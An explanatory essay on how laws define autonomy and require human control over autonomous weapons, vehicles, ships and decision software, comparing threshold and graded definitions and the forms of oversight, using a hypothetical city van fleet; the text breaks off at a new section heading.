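# Regulating Human Control over Autonomous Systems for Safety, and Defining Autonomy by Degrees of Control

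## What a human control requirement is and what it is meant to prevent

An autonomous system is a machine or program that, once started, performs a task without a person directing each step. Examples include driverless taxis and programs that check unemployment claims for fraud. A human control requirement is a legal duty to ensure that a person can direct, limit, stop or answer for what such a system does.

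Human control requirements are common. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, trace the first official one to a 2012 US Department of Defense directive, which requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Some US states have since added safety driver requirements to their laws on automated cars. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, cite a count of more than forty US government policies that call for human oversight of, or involvement in, an algorithm's decisions. These rules are meant to prevent different harms, and a rule that works well against one harm can be useless against another.

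### What the machine does by itself

An autonomous system has to sense its surroundings, interpret what it senses, decide what to do and then do it. Military writers call this cycle the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), and the more of it a machine can complete without people, the more autonomous it is. But a machine may perform some functions on its own and need people for others, so it isn't useful to ask which of two weapons is the autonomous one. Firlej and Taeihagh compare a precision-guided munition with the Samsung SGR-1 sentry gun. The munition moves and triggers by itself, and sometimes navigates by itself, but a person picks the target. The sentry gun finds targets with motion detectors but cannot move, navigate or fire on its own.

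Sea mines are a similar case. Once in the water, they select and attack ships without an operator, but programmers choose beforehand which acoustic signatures will set them off. The Strategist's *Regulating autonomous weapons* therefore calls them "two-thirds autonomous".

Road law also divides the work. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, excludes trip scheduling and the choice of destination from the driving task. The remaining functions are either operational or tactical, two categories that the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) redefined in March 2026. Operational functions are small corrections to steering, braking and speed, and the instant reactions that avoid a crash. Tactical functions are perceiving the surroundings and planning,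 deciding on and carrying out manoeuvres such as a lane change. So somebody still chooses the destination, even for a vehicle that counts as fully automated under EU law. Engineers have built scales to grade such mixtures of human and machine control, but the word "autonomous" describes a single function more reliably than it describes a whole machine.

### The vocabulary of loops

A human is *in the loop* when the system cannot complete the action until a person acts or approves. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes a 2012 Human Rights Watch definition of such systems as robots that select targets and deliver force "only with a human command". A human is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can override it, as in the supervised automatic modes of missile defences. A human is *out of the loop* when the system acts and nobody can intervene in time,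 as with a sea mine.

These labels depend on which loop is meant and how much time the human has. A pilot using the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile, identifies a hostile aircraft on radar and releases the missile, which then flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, finds the aircraft and steers into it. *Principles into Practice* points out that the pilot is in the loop if the loop is the decision to launch, and out of it if the loop is the guidance to the target. Firlej and Taeihagh imagine a weapon that picks its own target and gives a human a very short time to veto the attack. That human is nominally on the loop, but is effectively out of it if the time is too short to judge the target.

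The phrase "human in the loop" also refers to two different tasks. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), the task of preventing unintended harm comes from aviation, and the task of authorising consequential actions comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. A person employed to authorise actions may be badly placed to prevent unintended harm.

A *takeover* happens when a system reaches the limits of what it can do and passes a task back to a person during operation. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) gives the standard example of a car that lets its driver look away on the highway but requires the driver to resume control in other situations. Ordinary driver assistance involves no takeover in this sense, because the driver never gives the task away. According to a text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, such systems "only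 assist the driver but never replace the driver".

The *operating domain* is the set of places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is permitted or designed to operate. The EU's 2026 rules on automated parking, for example, limit the feature to parking areas its maker has specified and to speeds of no more than 30 km/h.

A *safe fallback* is what the system does by itself to reduce danger when it fails or gets no human answer. For a car, this usually means stopping at the roadside. Switching off immediately is not always safe. In the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019), safety engineer John McDermid notes that a car may need to keep working for a few tens of seconds to reach a safe stop, while a ship may need several days to reach port. A machine with a quick and dependable fallback can go longer without human help, so regulators need to know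 what the fallback is to decide how much to require of the human.

### The safety case for a person

Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons why a regulator might want a human in an automated process, including slowing the process down and saving jobs. The safety reasons are that a human can correct the machine and stand by in case it breaks.

One purpose of human control is to correct plain mistakes. Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MIDAS that flagged people for fraud, sent them questionnaires that often went unread and, if they didn't answer, began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. An audit later found that 93% of these fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% where a human had reviewed the case. The gap is large, but human review may not explain all of it, because the two sets of cases may have differed in other ways,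 and the error rate was high even with review.

A person may also notice something the designers didn't anticipate. For example, a program that estimates the risk of an operation may assume that the hospital can give a blood transfusion, but the patient may be a Jehovah's Witness who refuses one. In the most famous case, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a satellite warning of incoming American missiles in 1983. *Army of None*, Paul Scharre's book on autonomous weapons, recounts that Petrov told his superiors the system was malfunctioning, even though he put the odds of a real attack at 50/50. Sunlight reflecting off cloud tops had caused the false alarm. Petrov could also consult ground radars, which showed no missiles. This is only one case, however, and people remember it because it ended well.

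A person can also serve as a backstop, such as the pilot who takes the controls when the autopilot puts the plane into a dive, or the operator who shuts the system down. A backstop matters more for software than for a single human official, because a faulty program repeats its fault in every case it handles. Michigan eventually reversed some 44,000 fraud cases and refunded $21 million. Someone with the authority to halt the program after the first few hundred complaints could have prevented most of that.

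None of this has to be done by a person. McDermid's example of an emergency stop without a human is a stock exchange automatically suspending trading in a share when its price leaves a set range. If the aim is safety, human control is a means to it, and a device that prevents more harm than a person would is a better means.

### Dignity and blame

Human control can also be required to protect people's dignity. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) argues that humans should keep the final say or a right of review in fields such as credit, healthcare, employment and criminal justice. Crootof and colleagues distinguish two versions of the argument. In the weaker one, the human does something useful for the person affected, such as listening to an objection or explaining the outcome. In the stronger one, the presence of a human is itself a form of respect, so evidence that the machine makes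 fewer mistakes is irrelevant. Both versions support a right to have a person consider one's case, even if that is slower and no more accurate. This right has little bearing on how an autonomous van brakes, because braking does not involve judging a person.

If the concern is blame, the rule has to name a person or company who will answer for the result and require records that show what happened, but nobody need be at the controls. The states that discuss autonomous weapons at the UN have endorsed the principle that "human responsibility for decisions on the use of lethal force must be retained". Amoroso and Tamburrini note in *Toward a normative model of meaningful human control over weapons systems* that the international consensus goes no further. On a narrow reading, a state could honour the principle by naming a responsible commander without giving that commander any means of intervening.

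A human control requirement written for safety can end up only providing someone to blame. Crootof and colleagues borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a whole system's failure, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns lawmakers against such scapegoating because the failures are often outside the person's control. *Humanwashing* (2026) quotes a further objection, that oversight policies create a loophole that lets agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability" for the harm.

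Michigan settled a class action by promising to involve a human in every finding of fraud. The purpose of this promise determines what it requires. If the purpose is safety, the human needs the claimant's records, enough time to read them and the authority to drop the accusation, and success is measured by the error rate. Protecting the claimant's dignity requires a hearing, while having someone to blame requires an official's signature. A signature alone would satisfy the wording of the promise without preventing wrong accusations.

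### When the person is the weaker part

In August 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another vessel, and ten sailors died. The ship's new navigation system was prone to errors, so the captain ran it in manual mode, which seemed cautious. According to Crootof and colleagues, manual mode removed several safeguards without the captain's knowledge and let steering pass between stations without the helmsmen noticing. The screen showed which station had control, but in type too small to catch their attention. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, but no one who had developed or deployed the system is known to have faced any consequence.

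More human control made that ship less safe because the designers had given people a control they could not read, so the case does not show that people are bad at steering ships. The crashes of Boeing's 737 Max follow the same pattern. Boeing misled the regulator about an automated flight-control system, and the pilots' training materials lacked adequate information about it. Crootof and colleagues call the underlying mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The trap is to suppose that adding a person adds human strengths and changes nothing else. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, had already argued that automation changes what people do and does not merely replace it. People may do the changed job badly. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) notes that people's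 attention drifts when they watch reliable machines, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that people start to rubber-stamp decisions when they have too many to approve one by one.

Even a good human reviewer can increase the number of errors if the machine is accurate enough. Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer catches 80% of a machine's errors and wrongly overturns 1% of its correct decisions. If the machine errs in one decision out of ten, 100,000 decisions contain 10,000 errors, and review reduces the total to 2,900. If the machine errs in one decision out of a thousand, there are only 100 errors before review. The reviewer corrects 80 of them but overturns 999 correct decisions, which raises the total to 1,019.

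That sum treats all errors as equally serious, which they rarely are. Stopping a vehicle that was driving safely usually causes a delay of a few minutes, but failing to stop one that has not detected a pedestrian can kill someone. Many false alarms are therefore acceptable when a person can only move the machine towards its safe fallback, but not when the person can steer it into traffic. EU law on fully automated vehicles roughly follows this logic. A remote operator may ask the vehicle to make a safe stop, or confirm a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes while stationary, but "shall not drive" it. Vehicles that a person can also drive may switch between manual and automated driving only when stationary.

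The standard for the machine is also rising. UN News (2026) reported that a draft UN regulation requires automated driving systems to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Under the United Nations (2026) notification of 30 July, the regulation will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object. If a system meets the performance standard, handing control to an ordinary driver will not, on average, make the trip safer. A handover might still help in the rare situations that the system handles badly, provided it happens only in those situations.

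### Twenty vans and the order of decisions

Suppose a city licenses 20 driverless delivery vans with a top speed of 50 km/h, and one remote centre monitors all of them. Each van sends the centre a help request once an hour, and each request takes 90 seconds to handle.

All three loop positions occur in this fleet. The centre is out of the loop when a child runs into the road, because a van at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres every second. Staff are on the loop while they watch a van drive and have time to order a stop, and in the loop when a van has halted behind a fallen tree and waits for approval to go round it. Distance makes each of these harder. The Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* notes that network delays and missing information add to the risks of remote supervision. The city also cannot simply copy its terms from the UN draft. According to a proposal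 listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, the draft contains 19 references to remote functions but defines only one of them, remote termination.

Once the city knows which harm it wants to prevent, it has to decide whether its rule covers these vans, because a definition limited to machines that never need a person might exclude a van that needs help every hour. It then has to decide whether people must act while the vans are driving, set limits beforehand, or both. Before writing the duties, the city should test whether staff can perform them, because a duty they cannot perform will not protect anyone. It should then set conditions for relaxing the duties as the vans improve and restoring them if the vans get worse. The city should assign responsibility last, because it has to establish who can stop a van before it can fairly say who should answer for one that did not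 stop.

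## Deciding which systems the rule covers: full autonomy only, or every degree of it

A control requirement applies only to the systems its definition covers. A threshold definition covers only systems that can do the whole task without a person. A graded definition covers systems with any degree of autonomy and varies the duties by degree of autonomy or form of control. Many laws mix the two, and the quickest way to see what a given law does is to apply it to a system that can do almost all of the task without a person.

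### Scales of autonomy

Lawmakers took the idea of degrees of autonomy from engineers. In 1978, while studying how people control underwater vehicles remotely, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten ways to divide a decision between a person and a computer.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
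| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts on everything, ignoring the person |

A person is in the loop up to level 5 and on the loop at level 6. From level 7 up, the person learns of an action only after the machine has taken it, and so is usually out of the loop.

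In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens split the machine's work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function gets its own level of automation, so a system has four ratings. A night-vision display that highlights pedestrians for the driver rates high on the first function, somewhat lower on the second and zero on the other two. An automatic emergency brake rates high on all four, but only for one action in one kind of situation.

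The usual scale for road vehicles is standard J3016, from the engineering body SAE International. At Level 0, the car may give warnings or brake in an emergency, but the driver does all the sustained driving. A Level 1 system either steers or controls speed. A Level 2 system does both while the driver supervises and watches for problems. From Level 3 up, the system does all the driving in the conditions it is designed for. A Level 3 system can still ask the driver to take over, and the driver must respond. A Level 4 system reaches a safe fallback by itself if nobody responds. A Level 5 system does the same but isn't limited to particular conditions. The step from Level 2 to Level 3 matters most to lawmakers, because the system takes over watching the road from the driver.

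### What one number hides

According to Firlej and Taeihagh, a machine's place on such a scale depends on how often it needs an operator, how well it copes with an uncertain environment, and how far it can respond to the decisions its mission requires. A machine can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, it might need help only once a month in clear weather but be useless in fog, and a single number would have to average the two.

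Sheridan and Verplank's level 6 covers systems that give a person two seconds to veto an action and systems that give ten minutes, though only the latter leave time to think. SAE's Level 4 covers both a shuttle that drives slowly around a car park and a taxi on a motorway, and Level 4 doesn't account for how often remote staff have to help. An SAE level applies to a feature rather than a whole car, so the same car can be at Level 3 in a motorway traffic jam and at Level 2 ten minutes later.

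The level also depends on what the maker intends, so an inspector can't determine it by watching the car. A feature designed for a driver who supervises is Level 2, even if it completes most trips without the driver touching anything.

Specialists misuse these terms too. Firlej and Taeihagh write that most vehicles equipped with an automated driving system are at Level 2, but SAE reserves the term "automated driving system" for Levels 3 to 5. The mistake does little harm in a journal article, but in a statute it would change whether the rule covers a large share of new cars.

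### Four degrees for ships, and then none

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, sorted autonomous ships into four degrees to review how its existing rules would apply to them. The insurer West P&I sets out the degrees in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)*. A Degree 1 ship has seafarers aboard who are ready to take control, though some operations may run automatically and at times unsupervised. Degree 2 and 3 ships are controlled remotely, with seafarers on board at Degree 2 and none at Degree 3. A Degree 4 ship decides and acts by itself.

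The two middle degrees record where the human is but don't measure how much the machine does. A ship that someone steers by joystick from an office is no more independent than one steered from the bridge. Yet the remotely steered ship ranks above a Degree 1 ship whose machinery may run unattended for a while. A regulator has good reason to cover remote control, because a ship can lose its link to the shore. But a lost link needs a different remedy from a bad decision by the machine, and the degrees combine both problems in a single scale.

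In *Comments on documents MSC 102/5/1, MSC 102/5/7, MSC 102/5/27, MSC 102/5/32* (2022), the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), whose members survey and certify ships, proposed another starting point for defining autonomy: how people and devices share four phases of a task (situational awareness, analysis of alternatives, decision making and action). These phases are almost the same as the four functions of Parasuraman and colleagues.

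The IMO took this approach in its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), adopted in May, which leaves the four degrees out of its definitions. The Code still defines an autonomous ship as one that can operate independently of people "to a varying degree", but its working terms are "functions" and "modes of operation". A mode specifies whether a function runs autonomously or remotely, and whether people are on board. Equipment counts as autonomous if its makers designed and verified it to determine "control actions" without human intervention under specified conditions, and a control action is any of the same four phases. Each ship's safety certificate comes with a record that includes a summary of who or what does each task.

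News of the change has spread slowly. gCaptain, a shipping news site, described the code as covering four degrees of autonomy. Shahbakhsh (2026), in *Stop talking about degrees of autonomy*, explains that this is a mistake because one function on a ship may be autonomous while another is remotely controlled and a third needs people aboard. The arrangement can also change during a voyage with traffic, weather or connection quality.

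In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Friedman (2026), working from a draft, sees a contradiction in the code because it defines autonomous functions as free of human intervention but requires human oversight of them. The adopted wording seems less contradictory, because "autonomous" describes how the equipment arrives at an action, and a person can hold the power to override it without taking part in each action. Still, Friedman's reading is natural for anyone who takes "autonomous" to mean "without people", and the code does little to prevent it. The IMO has time to fix this. The code has been voluntary since 1 July 2026, and a mandatory version should enter into force in January 2032, according to the IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026).

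### The UN's wording for weapons

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that no international forum has agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons. The closest is the provisional *Rolling text* from the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The version of 18 December 2025 describes such a weapon as a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks.

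This is a threshold definition, with a clause under which a system still counts as an autonomous weapon if a human operator sets the parameters of the target. A commander might, for example, order a drone to attack any tank it finds in a certain valley in the next two hours. Without the clause, a government could argue that the commander selected the target by describing it, so no autonomous weapon was involved. The clause blocks that argument by distinguishing between describing a kind of target and choosing one. The same reasoning would cover sea mines, with their preset acoustic signatures, unless states use the option they have reserved to exclude certain types of system.

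An earlier draft, from July 2024, had a second safeguard, which extended the description to weapons that need "only nominal human input after activation" and so operate without proper human judgement. *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024), by the campaign group Article 36, which seeks limits on weapons, supported this addition as a guard against loopholes and bad-faith readings. Firlej and Taeihagh quote a US delegation to the same talks that raised a similar concern, observing that an operator "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve strikes would exercise little judgment, if any.

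The sentence is missing from the December 2025 version. That matters because the text's requirement of "context-appropriate human judgement and control" applies only to weapons that fit the description. If a weapon proposes 50 targets an hour to a soldier who approves them all, then on a literal reading the soldier intervenes and the weapon falls outside the description. The requirement, which was written to prevent thoughtless approval, would then not apply to it, although the ordinary law of war still would.

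There is a case for leaving the sentence out. An inspector can check whether a weapon has an approval button, but whether the approval is nominal depends on the operator's time, information and workload on the day. If the definition depends on those facts, a manufacturer can't know in advance which rules apply. A graded definition avoids this problem because it covers the weapon with or without the button, and the rule's duties address the quality of the approval.

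The draft has also added the word "identify" since 2024, when it referred only to selecting and engaging. If the rule covers only weapons that identify, select and engage targets alone, it may not cover a system in which a person labels the vehicles on a screen and the machine chooses which to hit and when.

### The Pentagon's three categories

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced the 2012 directive, uses three categories. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised system is an autonomous one whose operators can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous system "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A specific target group can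 be a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank, a distinction much like the one in the UN's clause on parameters.

The directive's basic duties on human judgment and testing apply to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but three senior officials must also approve some autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks and target objects, not people. The review is extra scrutiny, not a ban, though Lawfare, a site on national security law, reports that many people inside and outside the department have mistaken it for one.

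In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told the news site Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that qualified, or officials had waived the review for urgent military need. Gubrud (2015) had objected that the directive let developers go ahead with anything they could classify as semi-autonomous, including weapons intended to kill people.

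The wording helps such a developer. A weapon is autonomous if it *can* select targets alone, but semi-autonomous if its makers *intend* it to hit only what an operator selected. Homing missiles that lock on to a target after launch count as semi-autonomous if the crew follows procedures that make it likely that the seeker will detect only the chosen target. The same missile, with no change to its hardware, will select a ship itself if the crew fires it towards a busy harbour.

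The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* makes the related complaint that many existing weapons fit several of the definitions, depending on the mode they are in. The directive partly addresses this by classifying a weapon by its most autonomous intended mode. A weapon avoids review as semi-autonomous only if its makers don't intend it to work autonomously in any mode. Other regulators could copy that rule, though it would work better if it depended on what the weapon can do rather than what its makers intend.

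Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) criticised several of that year's changes to the definitions. The 2023 policy replaced the 2012 term "human operator" with "operator", though its glossary defines an operator as a person. By contrast, Firlej and Taeihagh report that the US Department of Transportation, in its 2018 guidance on automated vehicles, planned to let "operator" include an automated system. Under that definition, a machine could satisfy a rule that requires an operator to be in control, so anyone drafting such a rule needs to define the human as carefully as the machine.

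In 2026 the dispute moved to software. A presidential memorandum of 5 June ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The department does not appear to have published an updated version since. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that officials still picture an autonomous weapon as a drone or a missile, while the software that assigns targets to hundreds of drones increasingly makes the most important decision. They would define the weapon as any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is part of a munition or controls one.

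The directive's existing wording may already cover some of these cases. If software picks a drone's target, no operator has selected it, so the drone isn't semi-autonomous. But the directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", and a software company could claim that exclusion for its product. The UN text handles this better because it describes a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components. Bondar and Mande's proposal to include any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill is too broad, since it could cover a program that schedules fuel deliveries. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favours updating the present definitions over replacing them.

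### "Varying levels of autonomy" in the EU

The EU's AI Act has one of the broadest definitions in force. Article 3 describes an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The recitals define this autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". The Act therefore covers a program that only recommends a decision to an official as well as one that makes the decision.

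The EU AI Act covers systems with widely varying levels of autonomy, but it sets their duties by purpose rather than by how autonomous they are. A program that ranks job applicants is normally high-risk and has to meet the human oversight requirements of Article 14, even if a manager makes the final choice. A program that picks songs without supervision has no such duty. This makes sense if the aim is to prevent harm, because a bad recommendation about a person's job can do more damage than a fully automatic choice of music.

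The word "infers" limits what the definition covers. The recitals exclude systems that run only on rules written by people. If Michigan's MIDAS program worked that way, it would have fallen outside the Act, even though it took money from people's wages without anyone's approval. A definition can include many degrees of autonomy and still exclude a dangerous system because of how it was built.

### Cars just below the line

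California's Vehicle Code defines autonomous technology as technology that can drive a car "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator". It expressly excludes lane keeping, adaptive cruise control and similar aids, unless they can drive the car that way. A Level 2 car therefore falls below California's threshold for an autonomous vehicle, however much of the driving it does, as long as someone has to watch it.

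In December 2016, Uber put self-driving cars on the streets of San Francisco without a testing permit, arguing that they needed constant monitoring by the person behind the wheel and so were not autonomous. California's Department of Motor Vehicles disagreed and revoked the registrations of 16 cars. Uber moved them to Arizona, which required no such permit. Fifteen months later, one of its test cars struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe while the safety driver was looking at a phone. A California permit might not have prevented that death, and Uber did later obtain one, but its argument for not needing one had depended on the driver constantly monitoring the car.

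Tesla had more success with the same argument. It sold customers a feature called "Full Self-Driving Capability" and told the department in 2020 that it was Level 2 driver assistance. Companies testing under California permits had to report their collisions and how often their drivers took over, but Tesla did not have to file those reports for owners who used the feature on the same streets.

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report crashes involving Level 2 systems as well as those at Levels 3 to 5, though minor crashes had to be reported only for the higher levels. In roughly the first ten months, companies reported 392 crashes with Level 2 systems and 130 with the more automated ones. A rule limited to Levels 3 to 5 would have missed three quarters of these crashes. The counts can't be used to tell which kind of car is safer, because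 companies did not have to report the miles driven, and some cars transmit crash data automatically while others don't.

The order also removed the benefit of relabelling, at least for serious crashes, because a company that called its system Level 2 instead of Level 3 still had to report a death. Under a graded rule, a company can still argue for a lower grade with lighter duties. But it gains less by doing so than under a rule that covers only full autonomy, and it gains least where the grade depends on what the system does on the road rather than on what its maker says it is for.

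Once the rule covers Level 2 cars, its duties can follow the risk, which does not rise steadily with the level of automation. A Level 2 car depends on a driver who has little to do but must still pay attention. In an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that it closed in 2024, NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. A duty to check that the driver is watching belongs at Level 2 but would be pointless at Level 4, where there may be no driver. A law that starts at Level 3 can't impose this duty where it is most useful, and a law that only adds duties at each level would extend it to cars that may have no driver.

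### Where a broad definition goes wrong

One objection to a broad definition is that it covers ordinary machines. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) points out that even the common "select and engage" definition of autonomous weapons covers anti-radiation missiles, many loitering munitions, and the close-in guns that most navies have used for decades to shoot down missiles. It puts these weapons in the same class as the Terminators of science fiction. Most governments won't sign a treaty that bans the whole class, because it would ban defences they want to keep.

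That is a strong argument against a broad ban. It is much weaker against a broad set of duties, because a naval gun could fall under the definition and only have to meet testing requirements it already meets. Human Rights Watch describes such a treaty design, in which dozens of states have shown interest. The treaty would prohibit autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control or that target people, and regulate all the others.

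A graded definition needs a floor, or it would cover thermostats. Under the ship code, more automation does not by itself make a ship autonomous; the technology has to augment or replace functions that the crew would otherwise perform. The Pentagon's directive excludes unguided munitions and those that an operator guides by hand. Lawyers will still argue about which systems fall below the floor. But a company that crosses a high threshold may go from no duties to needing permits, tests and reports, while one that crosses a low floor might only have to report serious crashes. Companies therefore have less reason to dispute a low floor or design products to stay below it.

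People also object that "autonomous" loses its meaning if it describes both a lane-keeping system and a driverless taxi, and a buyer may then trust the lane-keeping system too much. This is a real danger, and SAE's standard advises against the word. The remedy is to choose a different label for the law's scope, such as "automated functions", and to keep strong words out of advertisements, while still covering the lane-keeping system.

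Cost is the hardest objection for supporters of graded definitions to answer, because someone must classify every covered product and someone at the agency must read the file. If a cheap feature such as emergency braking required a licence fee, some makers might leave it out, and more people would die as a result. Duties that arise only after an event, such as crash reports, avoid most of this expense. Approval before sale does not, and an agency with few engineers may be right to require it only for systems that work without a supervising person. A threshold is a reasonable way to limit expensive reviews, but the same threshold should not decide whether the law applies at all.

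Firlej and Taeihagh consider "autonomy" too vague to regulate. They propose that rules instead address the human role, specifying who carries out the action, who can intervene, and what the design must guarantee if nobody can. This is a better guide to writing duties than any of the scales, and the ship code comes close to it, but it does not settle which systems the rule covers. A rule that "a person must be able to intervene" would also cover lifts and washing machines unless it described the machines to which it applies. That description can avoid the word "autonomous", but it will have to name a function that a machine performs without someone directing each step, which is in effect a graded definition of autonomy.

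### The vans under each definition

Each of the city's driverless delivery vans needs a person's help for 90 seconds every hour. Although each van operates without help the other 97.5% of the time, a strict threshold definition leaves the vans outside the rule because they still need a person.

California's wording leaves the answer open to argument. The company would say that its remote centre monitors every van, and the city would reply that a van can drive between requests without anyone watching. On SAE's scale the vans are Level 4 if they reach a safe stop by themselves when nobody answers a request, because the standard treats remote advice as assistance, not driving. The three thresholds can therefore give three different results for the same van.

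The strict version also puts fewer duties on a company whose vans work worse, which gives it a reason not to fix them. If an update removed the vans' need for help, they would come under the rule, but if a faulty update made them request help every ten minutes, they would stay exempt.

A graded rule could cover any vehicle that both steers and controls its own speed on a public road, whether or not a person supervises, approves or assists. This would include the driverless vans. It would also include a rival firm's vans that use Level 2 systems with a driver on board, which none of the thresholds above would cover. It would exclude vehicles with only emergency braking or simple cruise control. The city would record who acts and who can intervene for each function, and set duties accordingly. The rival would have to check that its drivers are watching. The driverless fleet's operator would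 have to prove that its vans can stop safely without a response from the centre, and report how often they request one. If requests fall from one an hour to one a week, the city can change those duties without deciding again whether the van is autonomous.

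## Choosing the form of control: approval, supervision, remote control or limits set in advance

Once a rule covers the city's delivery vans, the city has to decide what role people should play in each action a van takes. A person could approve the action, supervise it, carry it out remotely, or only set limits on it in advance. Firlej and Taeihagh sorted these options into a typology based on what US officials had already asked for.

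### What US officials asked for

Firlej and Taeihagh wanted to know what officials mean by human control when they turn a broad policy into working rules. They compared defence and transport because the two departments had taken opposite public positions on whether machines need people. They began with the main policy document in each field, the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons and the Department of Transportation's 2018 guidance on automated vehicles (AV 3.0). They then read the more detailed rules beneath each one. For weapons, these included the army's targeting procedures, the process for approving new equipment and the rules on legal review. For vehicles, they were mostly state laws, because the federal government had issued only voluntary guidance. All the documents were public and dated from 2012 to 2018.

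This method relies on what officials wrote, so it doesn't show what soldiers and drivers did. Some of the military rules on when operators may use force are also classified. The study did not measure whether any of the rules prevented accidents, so its typology of government requirements can't show which form of control is safest.

US defence policy required human judgment over the use of force. Officials avoided the word "control" because it might suggest that an operator must constantly guide the weapon, and they told the UN talks that "judgment can be implemented through the use of automation". In practice, the directive required a well-tested design and a way to end an attack that was not going as intended. But it gave operators no guidance on when to step in, and in cases of urgent military need officials could waive both the testing and the human override, leaving only the legal review.

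Transport policy went the other way. AV 3.0 announced that federal rules would "no longer assume" that a driver is human or that anyone is on board. Some states still wanted a licensed person in the driver's seat, but Firlej and Taeihagh concluded that these states saw that person as a temporary backup. California allowed empty cars if a remote operator monitored them and could take over. Firlej and Taeihagh likened this approach to the weapons policy because both combine design requirements with a person as a last resort.

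The two departments used similar tools, although they disagreed in principle about the role of people. Their design requirements differed in purpose, since a weapon's design had to leave room for human judgment and a car's only had to make the car safe.

### Five forms of control

Firlej and Taeihagh used these rules to derive three forms of direct control, which a person exercises during operation, and two forms of indirect control, which people build into the system beforehand.

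| Form of control | Who operates | Who can intervene | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: human in the loop | Human | Human | A qualified operator who is actively present; a system that completes tasks in the time the operator intends |
| Direct: human on the loop | System | Human | An operator who is present and has the right credentials; a manual override that works at any time |
| Direct: remote control | System or human | Human | A link to a qualified operator; two-way communication; monitoring information |
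| Indirect: design control | System | System or human | Software testing and verification; compliance with the law; malfunction alerts; wireless communication and location technology; a data recorder; operator credentials |
| Indirect: ethical code | System | System | Everything that design control requires, plus ethical guidelines for developers |

The first row uses "in the loop" more narrowly than usual. Firlej and Taeihagh mean constant physical control, such as a person driving a car. That leaves no row for approval, in which the system prepares an action and a person lets it go ahead. But Michigan promised approval after its fraud program went wrong, and a van that has stopped behind a fallen tree also needs it.

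Remote control describes where the person is rather than what the person does, as do the two middle degrees of the IMO's old scale for ships. Firlej and Taeihagh acknowledge that a remote operator may be either in the loop or on the loop. A separate row for remote control is still useful because the communication link can fail, as it can with ships.

The ethical code concerns crashes that a vehicle can no longer avoid. Nobody can intervene at that point, so people contribute earlier, by choosing a principle for the vehicle to follow. AV 3.0 recommended testing vehicles in situations where a crash is imminent, but did not specify how they should behave. Firlej and Taeihagh call this form of control relatively undeveloped. It hardly needs its own category when all it adds to design control is a set of guidelines for developers.

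The table also has no place for limits on use, which is a larger gap. A speed cap, a ban on night driving or a map of permitted streets is neither a test of the software nor an intervention by an operator. A city that licenses vans may find these controls the easiest to impose.

### Limits on the machine, limits on its surroundings, and supervision

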